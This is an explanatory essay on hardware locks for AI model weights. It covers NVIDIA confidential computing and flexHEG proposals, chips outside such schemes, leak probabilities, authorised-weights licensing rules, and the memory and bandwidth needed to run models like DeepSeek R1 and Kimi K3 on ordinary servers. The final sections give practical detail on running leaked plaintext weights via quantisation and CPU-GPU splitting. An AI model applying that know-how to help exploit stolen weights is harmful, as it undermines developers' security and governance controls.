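# Chips outside the lock: how far hardware-locked AI model weights depend on every chip enforcing the rules

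## What does a hardware lock bind, and which chips fall outside it?

A hardware lock controls where an artificial intelligence (AI) model can run. The developer encrypts the model, and only approved chips receive the key that decrypts it. Researchers in AI governance have proposed such locks partly against theft, since a thief who copies the encrypted model cannot run it, and partly for treaties, since inspectors who know which chips can decrypt a model know where to look for it. Any such scheme covers only some of the world's chips, and the others can do the same arithmetic.

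The lock protects the model's weights, the very long list of numbers that makes up most of an AI model. A fairly short program combines the weights with an input. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes training as starting with random weights and a body of data, then changing the weights until the model does some task better. Running the finished model, called inference, means processing a user's input with the weights to get an output. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token needs another pass through the weights. The weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original, so anyone who has one can run the model without having paid for the training.

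Inference consists mostly of a huge number of multiplications and additions, many of which can happen at the same time. An AI accelerator is a chip built for that kind of work. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the usual reference point is the H100 from the American company NVIDIA, which has 80 gigabytes of fast memory in the same package as the processor. Large models do not fit on one such chip. Qwen3.5-397B, a model that NVIDIA uses in its own tests, has 397 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 400 gigabytes, which is the memory of five H100s, and processing requests takes more.

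### A locked model, step by step

Encrypting stored files and network traffic is an old practice. Protecting data while a processor works on it is harder, because the processor has to use the unencrypted values. Confidential computing uses hardware to provide this protection. It runs the computation in an isolated environment that even the server's owner cannot read, and that can prove to outsiders that it is genuine. NVIDIA sells this on its recent GPUs, and a locked model on one of them would go through these steps.

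1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key. The encrypted file can then sit on any disk anywhere.
2. The operator of the server puts the GPU into its protected mode and resets it. The GPU's firmware (the low-level software built into the device) wipes its memory and raises a hardware barrier against the rest of the machine.
3. The chip identifies itself by attestation, a signed statement of which chip it is and what software it is running. NVIDIA burns a private key, different for each chip, into the fuses of every H100 at manufacture, and the signature rests on that key. The verifier checks that the chip's certificate is genuine and that nobody has revoked it, then compares the reported software with a list of known good versions. The server's central processor (CPU) has to pass a similar check, because the weights travel through it.
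4. Only now does the key move. In the sequence that NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lays out, the model's decryption key goes into the protected part of the server after the check has succeeded.
5. Software in that protected part decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over a connection that is itself encrypted. Inside the GPU's memory they are ordinary readable numbers again, and the model runs. Attestation happens once, at the start, and does not slow down individual requests.

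One variant needs no separate release of the key. In public-key encryption, anyone may know the public key, but only the matching secret key can decrypt what the public key encrypts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest encrypting the weights with the public keys of the specific chips that will run them, so that only those chips can decrypt the weights.

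In both versions, the lock acts only when a chip obtains readable weights. A chip that fails the check has only encrypted data it cannot use. Decryption restores the developer's original weights exactly, with nothing in them that ties them to the lock or to any chip. Anyone who copies these decrypted weights from an approved machine, or takes the weights from the developer before encryption, can therefore run them on any sufficiently large computer. The lock also does not restrict what else an approved chip may run. That would require a further rule of the kind considered in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), where "compliance-locked" chips refuse forbidden workloads.

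### What is on sale and what is still a proposal

The idea of weights that open only on certain chips has mostly appeared as one item in larger plans. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, lists it as a possible rule alongside caps on the size of training runs and licences for large computations. The memo's whole list is conditional on all high-performance AI accelerators containing the mechanism. That November, Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the idea a separate entry among ways to find every running copy of a model, because if only named chips can run the model, an inspector needs to locate only those chips.

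Petrie and colleagues published the fullest design in April 2025, in a three-part study for the British research funder ARIA. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds a guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to an AI chip. Everything entering or leaving the chip must pass through the guarantee processor, a small auxiliary computer that can encrypt the weights so that only specified other flexHEG devices can decrypt them. The enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secrets, and it can also blow many microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. The design would be open to inspection, because states that distrust each other would have to rely on the same hardware.

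A modest lock can be built now, without waiting for flexHEGs. NVIDIA first released confidential computing in 2023, for the H100, and has since extended it to cover several GPUs at once, which large models need. Petrie and colleagues (2025) and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) are out of date in describing it as confined to a single GPU. A later mode covers servers with eight H100s or H200s, although NVIDIA dropped encryption on the links between the GPUs to gain speed. The newer B200 and B300 servers encrypt those links too, again for up to eight GPUs. The Rubin generation extends the protected environment to a whole rack, and partners' first systems are due in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

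The slowdown is small. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, and in its own tests of Qwen3.5 on B300s, throughput fell by 1 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the load.

The commercial product lacks resistance to a determined owner. It was developed for cloud computing, where customers want protection from other tenants and the operator's staff, and the operator wants to provide it. A lock under a treaty may have to hold against the data centre's owner. The H100's memory, for example, is not encrypted, and NVIDIA claims only that it is safe from "everyday physical attack tools". *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that commercial versions of these functions are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with the hardware in hand. Scher and Thiergart expect that such an attacker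 could extract a chip's private key unless the makers harden the chips substantially.

Ansari rates remote attestation that builds on today's commercial systems as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. FlexHEGs, and attestation that could withstand attack by a state, are rated as still needing research and development. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to reach adequate hardware security, and Ansari cites a further four years for wide deployment. These estimates are judgements, since nobody has yet built such hardware at scale.

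### Four reasons why a chip does not participate

A chip is participating only if it has the lock's functions, has them switched on, and is enrolled with whoever runs the scheme. An H100 in protected mode is therefore non-participating if no key-holder has it on its list. At present, each company that releases keys keeps its own list. Chips that could run the model but aren't participating fall outside the lock for one or more of four reasons.

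**Some chips were built without the necessary functions.** The A100, the H100's predecessor, is the clearest example. NVIDIA calls the H100 the first GPU to support confidential computing. The A100's generation already had encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions, but the on-chip root of trust and a start-up process that a remote party can check arrived only with the H100's generation. An A100 therefore cannot produce the proof that the lock requires, and a software update cannot add the missing circuitry.

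**The confidential-computing features may be turned off.** An H100 has three modes, and NVIDIA describes the one with none of these features active as standard operation. Whoever runs the server chooses the mode, using a command and a reset from the host machine. Operators have ordinary reasons to leave the features off, since the protected mode needs particular CPUs beside the GPU, slows traffic between the two, and disables the performance counters that engineers use to find bottlenecks. Changing the mode is enough to make such a chip meet the technical conditions, or to take a participating chip out. When a chip leaves the protected mode, the firmware wipes its memory, so a locked model already loaded is not exposed, but the chip can then run plaintext weights from elsewhere.

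**Its maker or government declines to join.** If China stayed out of a scheme, the Ascend accelerators made by the Chinese company Huawei would fall outside it too, whatever security circuits they contained. Ansari expects importing countries to resist remote locks because the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, would control them. China is also investing in its own chip industry to depend less on others. Attestation raises a smaller version of the same problem. On NVIDIA's system, the proof that a chip is genuine relies on a certificate from NVIDIA. A rival state would have to trust an American company's certificate, or the United States would have to trust a Chinese company's. Petrie and colleagues also concede that a state able to make chips could join an agreement and then gradually leave it by resuming production of chips without the mechanism.

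**Some chips were never meant for AI.** A gaming graphics card is built for games, but it does the same kind of arithmetic as data-centre GPUs. The proposals mostly leave such cards out on purpose. CNAS wanted the mechanisms primarily on data-centre chips, with perhaps some limited ones on consumer GPUs if those came under export controls. Scher and Thiergart think it is likely infeasible to bring all consumer hardware under a governing authority, but that this may matter less if a model runs much more slowly there than on data-centre chips. Ordinary CPUs belong in this group too. In NVIDIA's arrangement, a server CPU helps to guard the locked model, but an identical CPU elsewhere could run a plaintext copy by itself, slowly.

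A chip can fall outside the lock for more than one reason. An old gaming card, for example, lacks the functions and was never meant for AI. A Huawei chip, however, could have every function and still not be on anyone's list. It helps to distinguish the reasons because their remedies differ. Changing a setting might turn on an unused feature on an H100, but an A100 would need new hardware and Huawei's Ascend would need an agreement.

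### Counting unlike chips

Analysts add up such a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100. They usually compare chips by peak operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work, so a chip with half the H100's peak rate counts as half a unit. With this unit, they can state a scheme's coverage, the share of the world's AI computing power in participating chips, and the residual compute, the absolute amount in all other chips.

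An H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed, but inference also depends on memory. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main limit while a language model reads the prompt is how fast the chip calculates, but while the model writes its answer, the limit is more often how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. On NVIDIA's published specifications, an A100 performs about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so it counts as about a third of an H100-equivalent. Yet the larger version of the A100 has the same 80 gigabytes of memory as an H100 and reads it roughly three fifths as fast. Five of these A100s can hold as much data as five H100s, but they count as fewer than two H100-equivalents.

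A chip's rating in H100-equivalents doesn't account for software. Most AI programs rely at some level on CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its own GPUs, and a chip from another maker needs equivalent software before it can run a given model well. Until engineers have written it, the chip may perform far below its rating.

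## When does it matter that some chips do not enforce the lock?

A chip outside the scheme never receives a key, so someone with a warehouse of old A100s and a copy of the encrypted file still could not run the model. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a paper on the design of AI computers, calls this kind of lock a form of digital rights management, the technology that restricts films and music to approved players. On this view, the number of chips outside the scheme hardly matters.

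Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the flexHEG study, use this argument to exempt gaming cards. They accept that malicious actors will always find a modest amount of uncontrolled hardware, enough to run a model or fine-tune one (train a finished model further for a particular purpose). But if flexHEGs protect the legitimate developers, these actors probably could not get the weights of a powerful model, so they would probably pose no significant threat. New restrictions on gaming cards would achieve little anyway, since nobody could practically recall the cards already sold.

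The same reasoning applies to any other chip without a key, as long as no plaintext copy gets out. But in the same study, Aarne and Petrie list attacks on a flexHEG system and roughly how many devices each would require. Breaking a treaty's limits on training requires compromising a large number of chips. Breaking rules about deployment or fine-tuning takes only a few, or more for larger violations. Extracting a powerful model from the system "may only require compromising one device".

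Both claims can be true if compromising even one device is extremely hard, but then the case for ignoring gaming cards depends on the security of every device that ever holds the model. Aarne and Petrie say that early enclosures could not be considered fully tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access to the device, so they want inspectors to check randomly chosen chips.

### How plaintext gets out

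The most obvious source of readable weights is a participating device, which has to hold them while the model runs. Like CNAS, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that current trusted hardware was not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries.

To protect model weights, a chip has to stop a break-in, not just reveal it afterwards. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes an enclosure that shows signs of tampering from one that responds by disabling the chip before an attacker can extract its secrets. The first kind is enough for checking claims about past computations, because nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Ansari likewise recommends evidence of tampering as the standard for governance hardware, modeled on nuclear inspections. That standard suits a limit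 on training, because violating the limit takes many chips and a long time. But if an inspector finds an opened enclosure a month after a break-in, the weights have already been stolen.

Weights can also leak before anyone encrypts them. The training cluster works on unencrypted weights and saves copies of them during training. The flexHEGs that Petrie and colleagues propose could encrypt those copies, but only if the training cluster were built from them, and NVIDIA's protected mode does not yet work across the hundreds or thousands of accelerators in a frontier training run. For now, a developer would probably apply the lock after training, so it would not stop an employee who copied the weights earlier.

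Sometimes a developer makes an unlocked copy on purpose. It may want to run the model on older GPUs it already owns or, since some developers use chips from several makers, on chips the scheme does not recognise. Those chips cannot prove to a key-holder that they enforce the lock, so the developer has to give them unencrypted weights and protect the building by ordinary means. They matter even before any theft, because the developer made the unlocked copy to run on them.

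A flexHEG rule could forbid such copies. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices could block the transfer of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation to a non-flexHEG device. They could also log that a model's weights had gone only to a named set of flexHEGs, and that none of those flexHEGs had passed the weights on. Under that rule, a developer could not run its best models on its older chips.

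A state can also leave the scheme and keep a copy of the weights. It could order its own developers to surrender any plaintext weights they hold, without any chip failing. A foreign company's model on sealed devices in its territory would be safer, since the key-holder could stop issuing keys and licences. But the state would still have the devices and would no longer need to hide its attempts to break into them. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) takes a secret private project with a budget of about a billion dollars as the primary adversary, and treats a state that openly tries to unlock the chips it has as a harder, more ambitious case to defend against. Aarne and Petrie rely on the threat of retaliation to deter attacks that inspectors can detect, but that threat may be less of a deterrent to a government that has already decided to leave.

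Some versions of the scheme would deliberately let a state keep using a model after leaving the scheme. Petrie and colleagues consider giving a rival state irrevocable, private use of a leading developer's model on sealed devices, to make the developer's lead less threatening. The state would still have to break a device to get the weights.

### A small chance, many times over

Let *p* be the chance that a given device leaks the plaintext in a year, and *n* the number of devices that hold the model. If the failures are independent, the chance that no device leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

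1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 100,000 devices has a one-in-a-million chance of a breach each year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent a year and about 39 per cent over five years. The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a rate for real devices. To keep the yearly risk for the whole fleet below 1 per cent, each device's chance would have to be about one in ten million.

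Only chips that receive the key to this model count towards *n*. A developer that gave the key to 1,000 chips would face a yearly risk of about 0.1 per cent on the same assumptions, however many other chips took part in the scheme. But a popular model needs many chips, so the developer would have to give up sales to keep the number that low.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, because the devices would share a few designs and much of their firmware. Aarne and Petrie worry about batches compromised at the factory and backdoors inserted into the design. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. Suppose that, on top of the independent risk, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that an attacker finds and uses a flaw common to every device. The yearly risk rises from 9.5 to about 11.3 per cent for 100,000 devices,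 and from 0.1 to about 2.1 per cent for 1,000. Restricting the key to fewer devices therefore reduces the risk by a much smaller proportion than it would if the risks were independent.

In this example, the shared flaw makes the one-in-a-million estimate wrong for all the devices at once. Each device's true chance of a leak is about one in fifty. If it really were one in a million with every cause included, the chance of at least one leak could not exceed *n* × *p*, or 10 per cent, however the failures were related. If they tended to happen together, it would be lower than 9.5 per cent.

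Attackers also choose their targets, and an attacker who fails at one site can try another. A thousand devices in a badly guarded building, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of leaking, would add as much to the expected number of leaks as 100,000 devices that each have a one-in-a-million chance. An average over the fleet hides this difference in risk between devices.

Some of the proposed safeguards work much better against bulk tampering than against a single bad device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart or otherwise test one in every thousand finished flexHEGs. If an attacker has compromised 1,000 devices, this has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, but if only one device is compromised, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent. Their plan has other layers, including independent testing of every guarantee processor and random allocation of devices to buyers, and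 they think it would be extremely difficult to get even a few compromised devices through all of them. Petrie (2024) says in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The difficulty of repeating an attack would hinder someone who wants thousands of unlocked chips, but not someone who wants the weights and can stop after the first success.

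If the developer learns of a leak the next morning, it can revoke the device's certificate, stop releasing the key and let existing licences expire. These measures all withhold something that a chip needs from outside. Petrie and colleagues regard refusing to renew a licence as the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, since its owner could block a shutdown signal. Plaintext weights need nothing from outside, so these measures cannot recall them. Revocation does keep the broken device from getting the next model, and the stolen model will gradually fall behind newer systems.

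In the meantime, whoever holds the plaintext weights can fine-tune the model or combine its weights with those of other models, perhaps producing a model more capable than the scheme's limits allow. Petrie and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that this would add more capability than a tenfold increase in computing power would.

### Which chips can run a leaked model

Encryption alone does not restrict what else a participating chip may run. Even if participating chips held 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, a thief could run the stolen model on them as well as on the other 10 per cent. Confidential computing might even hide the stolen model from the company that owned the server.

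Encryption controls which chips can run a given model. To stop a participating chip from running leaked plaintext weights, the scheme also needs an authorised-weights rule, under which the chip runs only approved weights.

| Chip | Encrypted weights | Leaked plaintext, encryption alone | Leaked plaintext, authorised-weights rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating, with the model's key | Runs | Runs | Runs only if the approval covers this chip |
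| Participating, without the key | Does not run | Runs | Does not run |
| Non-participating | Does not run | Runs | Runs |

The middle column is the same in every row, so without the rule, raising coverage from 10 to 90 per cent does not limit what a thief can do with a leaked model. Higher coverage may still make a leak less likely, because a developer whose whole fleet can enforce the lock has less reason to make unlocked copies. Where the rule is in force, coverage limits the thief to the residual compute.

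### How an authorised-weights rule could work

Most proposals for licensing chips control whether a chip may work, rather than which models it may run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computing work, after which the chip shuts down or slows. Petrie's off-switch would spread thousands of small circuits across a chip, each blocking some essential operation unless it had recently received a valid licence. Under either scheme, a licensed chip could run anything, including a stolen model.

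An authorised-weights rule needs licences that also name the weights. It could work as follows.

1. The authority computes a hash of the approved weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes.
2. It signs a licence containing the hash, the identities of the chips that may run the weights, and an expiry date.
3. When a chip loads a model, its security processor computes the hash again, checks the signature against a public key built into the hardware, and compares the two hashes.
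4. If anything fails to match, the chip does not run the model.

The licence has to specify which chips may run the model, because a leaked model may well be an approved one. A popular commercial model would be approved to run in its developer's data centres. If the licence covered only the weights, an exact stolen copy would pass the check on every participating chip.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on monitoring large training runs, compares this kind of hardware lock to Apple's devices, which run only signed programs. It also describes a milder arrangement, in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory and inspectors check the snapshots later. That might restrain a company that expects to still be operating when the inspection happens, but it would do less to stop a thief who is willing to disappear before then.

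A harder problem is that AI accelerators also do other work, such as climate modelling, and a chip processes a model's weights like any other numbers. If the rule applied only to files that users labelled as models, a thief could leave off the label. A stricter version forbids everything by default. Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset", under which a chip without a general licence runs only workloads that authorities have signed as safe. These might include a particular model with particular safeguards, or a common simulation. Most chips used for inference could run this way all the time, and only people developing new models would need a general licence.

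The developers' chips are then another gap in the lock. Training changes the weights at every step, so no list of approved hashes can cover it, and a chip licensed to train could also run a leaked model. Estimates of the compute available to a thief should therefore count these chips along with the residual compute, unless someone supervises their owners by other means.

Where the rule applies, it changes how much work an attacker has to do. Petrie points out that a cyber attacker usually needs to win only once, while the defender has to win every time. His off-switch reverses this, because the attacker must get past every security circuit without damaging the chip. Similarly, when a whole fleet is under an authorised-weights rule, one compromised device may be enough to release the plaintext, but the thief must then defeat the rule on every participating chip used to run it. A single running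 copy of a model the size of Qwen3.5 would need only a handful of chips, so the rule is better at preventing large-scale use than at preventing use altogether.

None of this exists yet. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer begins active work. The displaced chips would still work, and many could run finished models.

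### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

A less restrictive rule would let chips run everything except the models on a forbidden list. Ordinary users would hardly notice it. But a list of hashes would catch only exact copies, because changing even one weight changes the hash. Fine-tuning a model also changes it, as does quantising, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The authority could match models by resemblance instead, but then it would have to decide how similar is too similar, and a thief could keep altering the copy until it passed. A secretly trained model would not be on the list until somebody discovered it.

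Chips would also have to receive the latest list, and an owner who wanted to run a newly forbidden model would have a reason to block the update. Petrie and colleagues address this by making rulesets expire after a fixed period. The device then stops working or falls back on a more restrictive ruleset.

A permitted list errs on the side of safety, since an altered copy has no approval. But a harmless new model also lacks approval until someone grants it. Approvals can also be mistaken, and Petrie and colleagues warn against making them irrevocable because a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release. They also note that letting individual states approve workloads for themselves could undermine international rules.

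### What the rule would cost

A forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes something very close to a permitted list, in which a GPU would refuse to load a model without a safety certificate. Websites similarly need certificates to show that they encrypt their visitors' data. The author is concerned about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Nobody can monitor how these models are used the way a company monitors a model on its own servers.

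The author admits that nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, so the certificate might instead show only that the file is the developer's original release. This would block versions fine-tuned for harm, but also every harmless version made by a researcher or hobbyist. Developers of open models would need the authority's signature before participating chips would run their models, and a new signature for each update or quantised version. The post says that most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so an American authority would in effect decide which Chinese models could run on participating chips. Neither Beijing nor Washington seems likely to accept the other having such power over its models.

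Exemptions would spare many of these users. The post suggests applying the rule only to models at or above ASL-3, a level the AI company Anthropic uses for more dangerous capabilities. But a chip cannot determine a model's capabilities from its weights, so someone would have to test each model first, or the chip would have to rely on a crude proxy such as size. Petrie and colleagues would instead exempt small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside, because they argue such clusters could not do anything highly dangerous. That seems reasonable for training, but for a leaked model it works only if the permitted cluster is too small to run the model usefully. They also concede that size limits can be gamed, since several networks can work as one larger system while each chip detects only its own part.

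All users would pay something for the hardware. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1 or 2 per cent in typical circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. The chipmaker may need persuading too, and the forum post raises the question of why NVIDIA would add a feature that limits what its customers can run.

People with isolated computers have a further objection. An earlier post, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, proposed that chips should stop working unless they regularly received a "green light" from a regulator. One commenter replied that this would disable machines kept off the internet because they handle classified or sensitive personal data. It would also give whoever controlled the signal a kill switch over any critical infrastructure that used large numbers of GPUs. The first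 problem is fairly easy to solve. As another commenter pointed out, an offline machine can check a signed licence file that names the hardware and the period of validity.

Concerns about the kill switch are harder to dismiss. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could very easily have great power over how people use the devices, and they suggest requiring signatures from all or most of a group of governments. Ansari found no prototype of such joint control and expects importing countries to resist remote locks.

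## What does it take to run decrypted weights, and can an ordinary computer do it?

Running a decrypted copy of a large model takes a machine with enough memory to hold the weights and enough memory bandwidth to read them again for each token. Serving many users at once also takes high arithmetic throughput. Data-centre GPUs have high bandwidth and arithmetic throughput, but it takes several to hold a large model. Ordinary servers have plenty of memory, moderate bandwidth and low arithmetic throughput, which is enough to run one slow copy of some very large models.

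### Holding the weights

Many of the published tests on ordinary hardware use R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released openly in January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the model's size as 671 billion weights, of which R1 uses only 37 billion in each pass. At one byte (8 bits) per weight, R1 takes up 671 GB. The RTX 5090, a high-end NVIDIA gaming card, has 32 GB, so the weights alone would fill 21 cards. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB, slightly too little to hold the weights.

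Ordinary server memory costs about $3 per gigabyte, and the fast memory packaged with data-centre GPUs costs about $30, according to Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design*. At those prices, enough memory for R1 costs about $2,000 in a server and $20,000 on GPUs. Memory prices swing widely, and these figures exclude the rest of the server. A server with two processors can easily hold a terabyte of memory.

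A home computer can't hold R1's weights in memory, because desktop motherboards typically accept no more than 256 GB. The owner could leave the weights on a solid-state drive and read them as the model needs them, but at 7 GB per second, a good speed for such a drive, R1 would produce one token about every five seconds.

### How fast one copy can go

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a selection step chooses eight of them for each token. Every token also passes through a shared expert and through attention layers, which relate it to the earlier text. Because most of the experts are skipped, R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion stored weights for each token.

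When a single user is waiting for an answer, the processor fetches each active weight from memory, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and moves on to the next. The fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic, so it sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token.

R1 at 8 bits requires reading 37 GB of weights for each token. A server processor with twelve channels of DDR5-6000 memory can move 8 bytes through each channel 6 billion times a second, or 576 GB per second in total. It therefore cannot generate more than about 16 tokens per second (576 ÷ 37).

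Intel's engineers tested R1 on a server with two Xeon 6980P processors and no GPU. They reported the results in *Cost Effective Deployment of DeepSeek R1 with Intel® Xeon® 6 CPU* (2025), a post on the blog of LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, a free program for running language models. With 8-bit weights, R1 ran at 14.7 tokens per second. A model with 70 billion weights and no experts ran at only 13.1 on the same server. That model is about a tenth of R1's size, but the server has to read nearly twice as many bytes for each token.

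The speed Intel measured on the Xeon server was also only a third of the theoretical maximum. The server's memory can in theory deliver about 1,690 GB per second, enough for 46 tokens per second. The code for the experts used 85 per cent of the available bandwidth, so most of the loss must have come from elsewhere. Intel lists overhead in the Python code and duplicate reads of the stored conversation among the things to improve.

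The ceiling assumes that each pass produces one token, so one way around it is to produce several per pass. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on DeepSeek's later models, describes an extra module that predicts several tokens ahead. A program can use these predictions as guesses and check several of them in a single pass. The gain is smaller for a mixture-of-experts model than for other models, because each guessed token may need different experts, which the machine must also read.

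### The same sum for models of 2026

Kimi K3 is a better stand-in than R1 for a stolen frontier model. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published K3's weights on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). On one test of office work, K3 ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

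Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format, with 104 billion active per token. At half a byte per weight, a simple estimate is 52 GB per token, which would allow 11 tokens per second on the processor with 576 GB per second.

The true ceiling is probably much lower, because some of the weights seem to take up far more than 4 bits each. K3 has 92 layers with 896 experts each. The dimensions on the card imply about 33 million weights per expert, or 2.72 trillion across all the experts. The 4-bit format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the experts to about 1.45 TB. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the downloaded files at 1.56 TB, which leaves 0.11 TB for everything else.

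For each token, K3 uses 16 experts per layer, or about 49 billion weights in all. It uses the other 55 billion active weights for every token. If those account for the extra 0.11 TB, they take up two bytes each, so Moonshot AI appears to have left them at 16 bits. One token would then require reading about 26 GB of experts and 111 GB of other weights, which would limit the processor to about 4 tokens per second. This is only an estimate from published sizes, but it shows that a count of active weights can be misleading.

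DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, suits ordinary servers better. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that it has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active for each token, with the experts stored in 4-bit numbers and the rest in 8-bit. Generating one token therefore requires reading roughly 25 to 49 GB, depending on how the active weights divide between the two formats. That limits the same processor to at most 12 to 23 tokens per second. How well a leaked model runs on ordinary hardware will depend a good deal on design choices its developer made for other reasons.

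### Using fewer bits

Quantisation raises the ceiling because the processor has fewer bytes to read. Wang and colleagues report that a common 4-bit version of R1 needs 404 GB of memory. That is more than half of the original 671 GB because this version keeps some weights at higher precision. If the active weights shrink in the same proportion, each token requires reading about 22 GB, and the processor's ceiling rises from 16 to 26 tokens per second.

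Quantisation loses some quality because every weight becomes a rougher approximation. Wang and colleagues list it as one reason local copies fall short of cloud services. The loss depends on the method and the task, and it generally grows quickly below 4 bits per weight. Someone who wanted a stolen model for difficult work would have reason to avoid quantisation.

With newer models, the developer may already have done the quantising. Moonshot AI fine-tuned K3 to work well with 4-bit weights, so a thief would get the smaller file without any further loss of quality, but would have less room to shrink it. Most of the remaining reduction would come from the weights that K3 appears to store at 16 bits. If those were also reduced to 4 bits, each token would require about 55 GB instead of 137 GB, with an unknown loss of quality.

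### Splitting a model between CPU and GPU

A mixture-of-experts model splits naturally between a GPU and a CPU. The attention layers and shared experts are fairly small and run for every token, so they can go on the GPU. The other experts take up most of the memory, but only a few run at a time, so they can stay in ordinary memory and run on the CPU.

KTransformers, a free program from Tsinghua University, works this way. Its publisher, kvcache-ai, ran the 4-bit version of R1 with 382 GB of ordinary memory and 14 GB of GPU memory, which many gaming cards have. It produced 8.7 tokens per second with one 32-core processor and 11.3 with two. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, produced 4.5 on two such processors. KTransformers could reach 13.7 by using six experts per layer instead of eight, but that changes the model and may make its answers worse.

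Splitting a model doesn't by itself change the weights, so it needn't reduce quality. Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot AI model, on a split system without quantising them further. The models scored 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points below their developers' own results on two tests of general knowledge, which the team attributes to differences in settings.

Splitting the model between the GPU and the CPU slows it down because the two chips take turns. In each of R1's 61 layers, the GPU works for about 350 microseconds and then the CPU works for about 450, so a token takes just under 50 milliseconds. With two users, the system can work on one user's attention layers and the other's experts at the same time, which raises total output by about half.

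K3 might gain even more from a split between GPUs and the CPU. Four RTX 5090s have 128 GB of memory, just enough for the 111 GB of weights that K3 appears to use for every token. The CPU would then read only the 26 GB of experts for each token, which at 576 GB per second would raise the ceiling from 4 tokens per second to about 22. The whole system would be slower than that because the GPUs need time for their part, and the server would still need about 1.45 TB of ordinary memory.

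Researchers are still improving the technique. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) presents Apex, a system built on KTransformers that decides during the run whether the CPU or the GPU should handle each expert. Copying an expert to the GPU may be worthwhile when many tokens need it, but the CPU can often finish sooner when only one token does.

### What else has to come with the weights

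A weights file does not include the program that runs the model. Whoever writes that program has to know what each table of numbers is for, and small design changes can matter. DeepSeek-V4 chooses its experts with a different formula from DeepSeek-V3, and in its first few layers a fixed rule assigns experts according to the token. A program written for V3 would therefore send V4's tokens to the wrong experts.

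Open-weight developers publish this information. A thief might have to steal it or work it out, but anyone who takes plaintext weights from a running server has a good chance of finding the program on the same machine. The thief could also learn a lot from the names and sizes of the tables in the file.

Number formats cause more trouble. R1's weights are 8-bit floating-point numbers, and current Intel and AMD server processors have no circuits for arithmetic in that format. A program can convert the weights to 16 bits beforehand, but then they take up twice the memory. Intel's engineers kept the 8-bit file and converted each weight as the processor needed it. The conversion initially took 60 to 70 clock cycles, and they halved that time by skipping checks for rare special values. The model's accuracy on two standard tests matched that of the GPU version.

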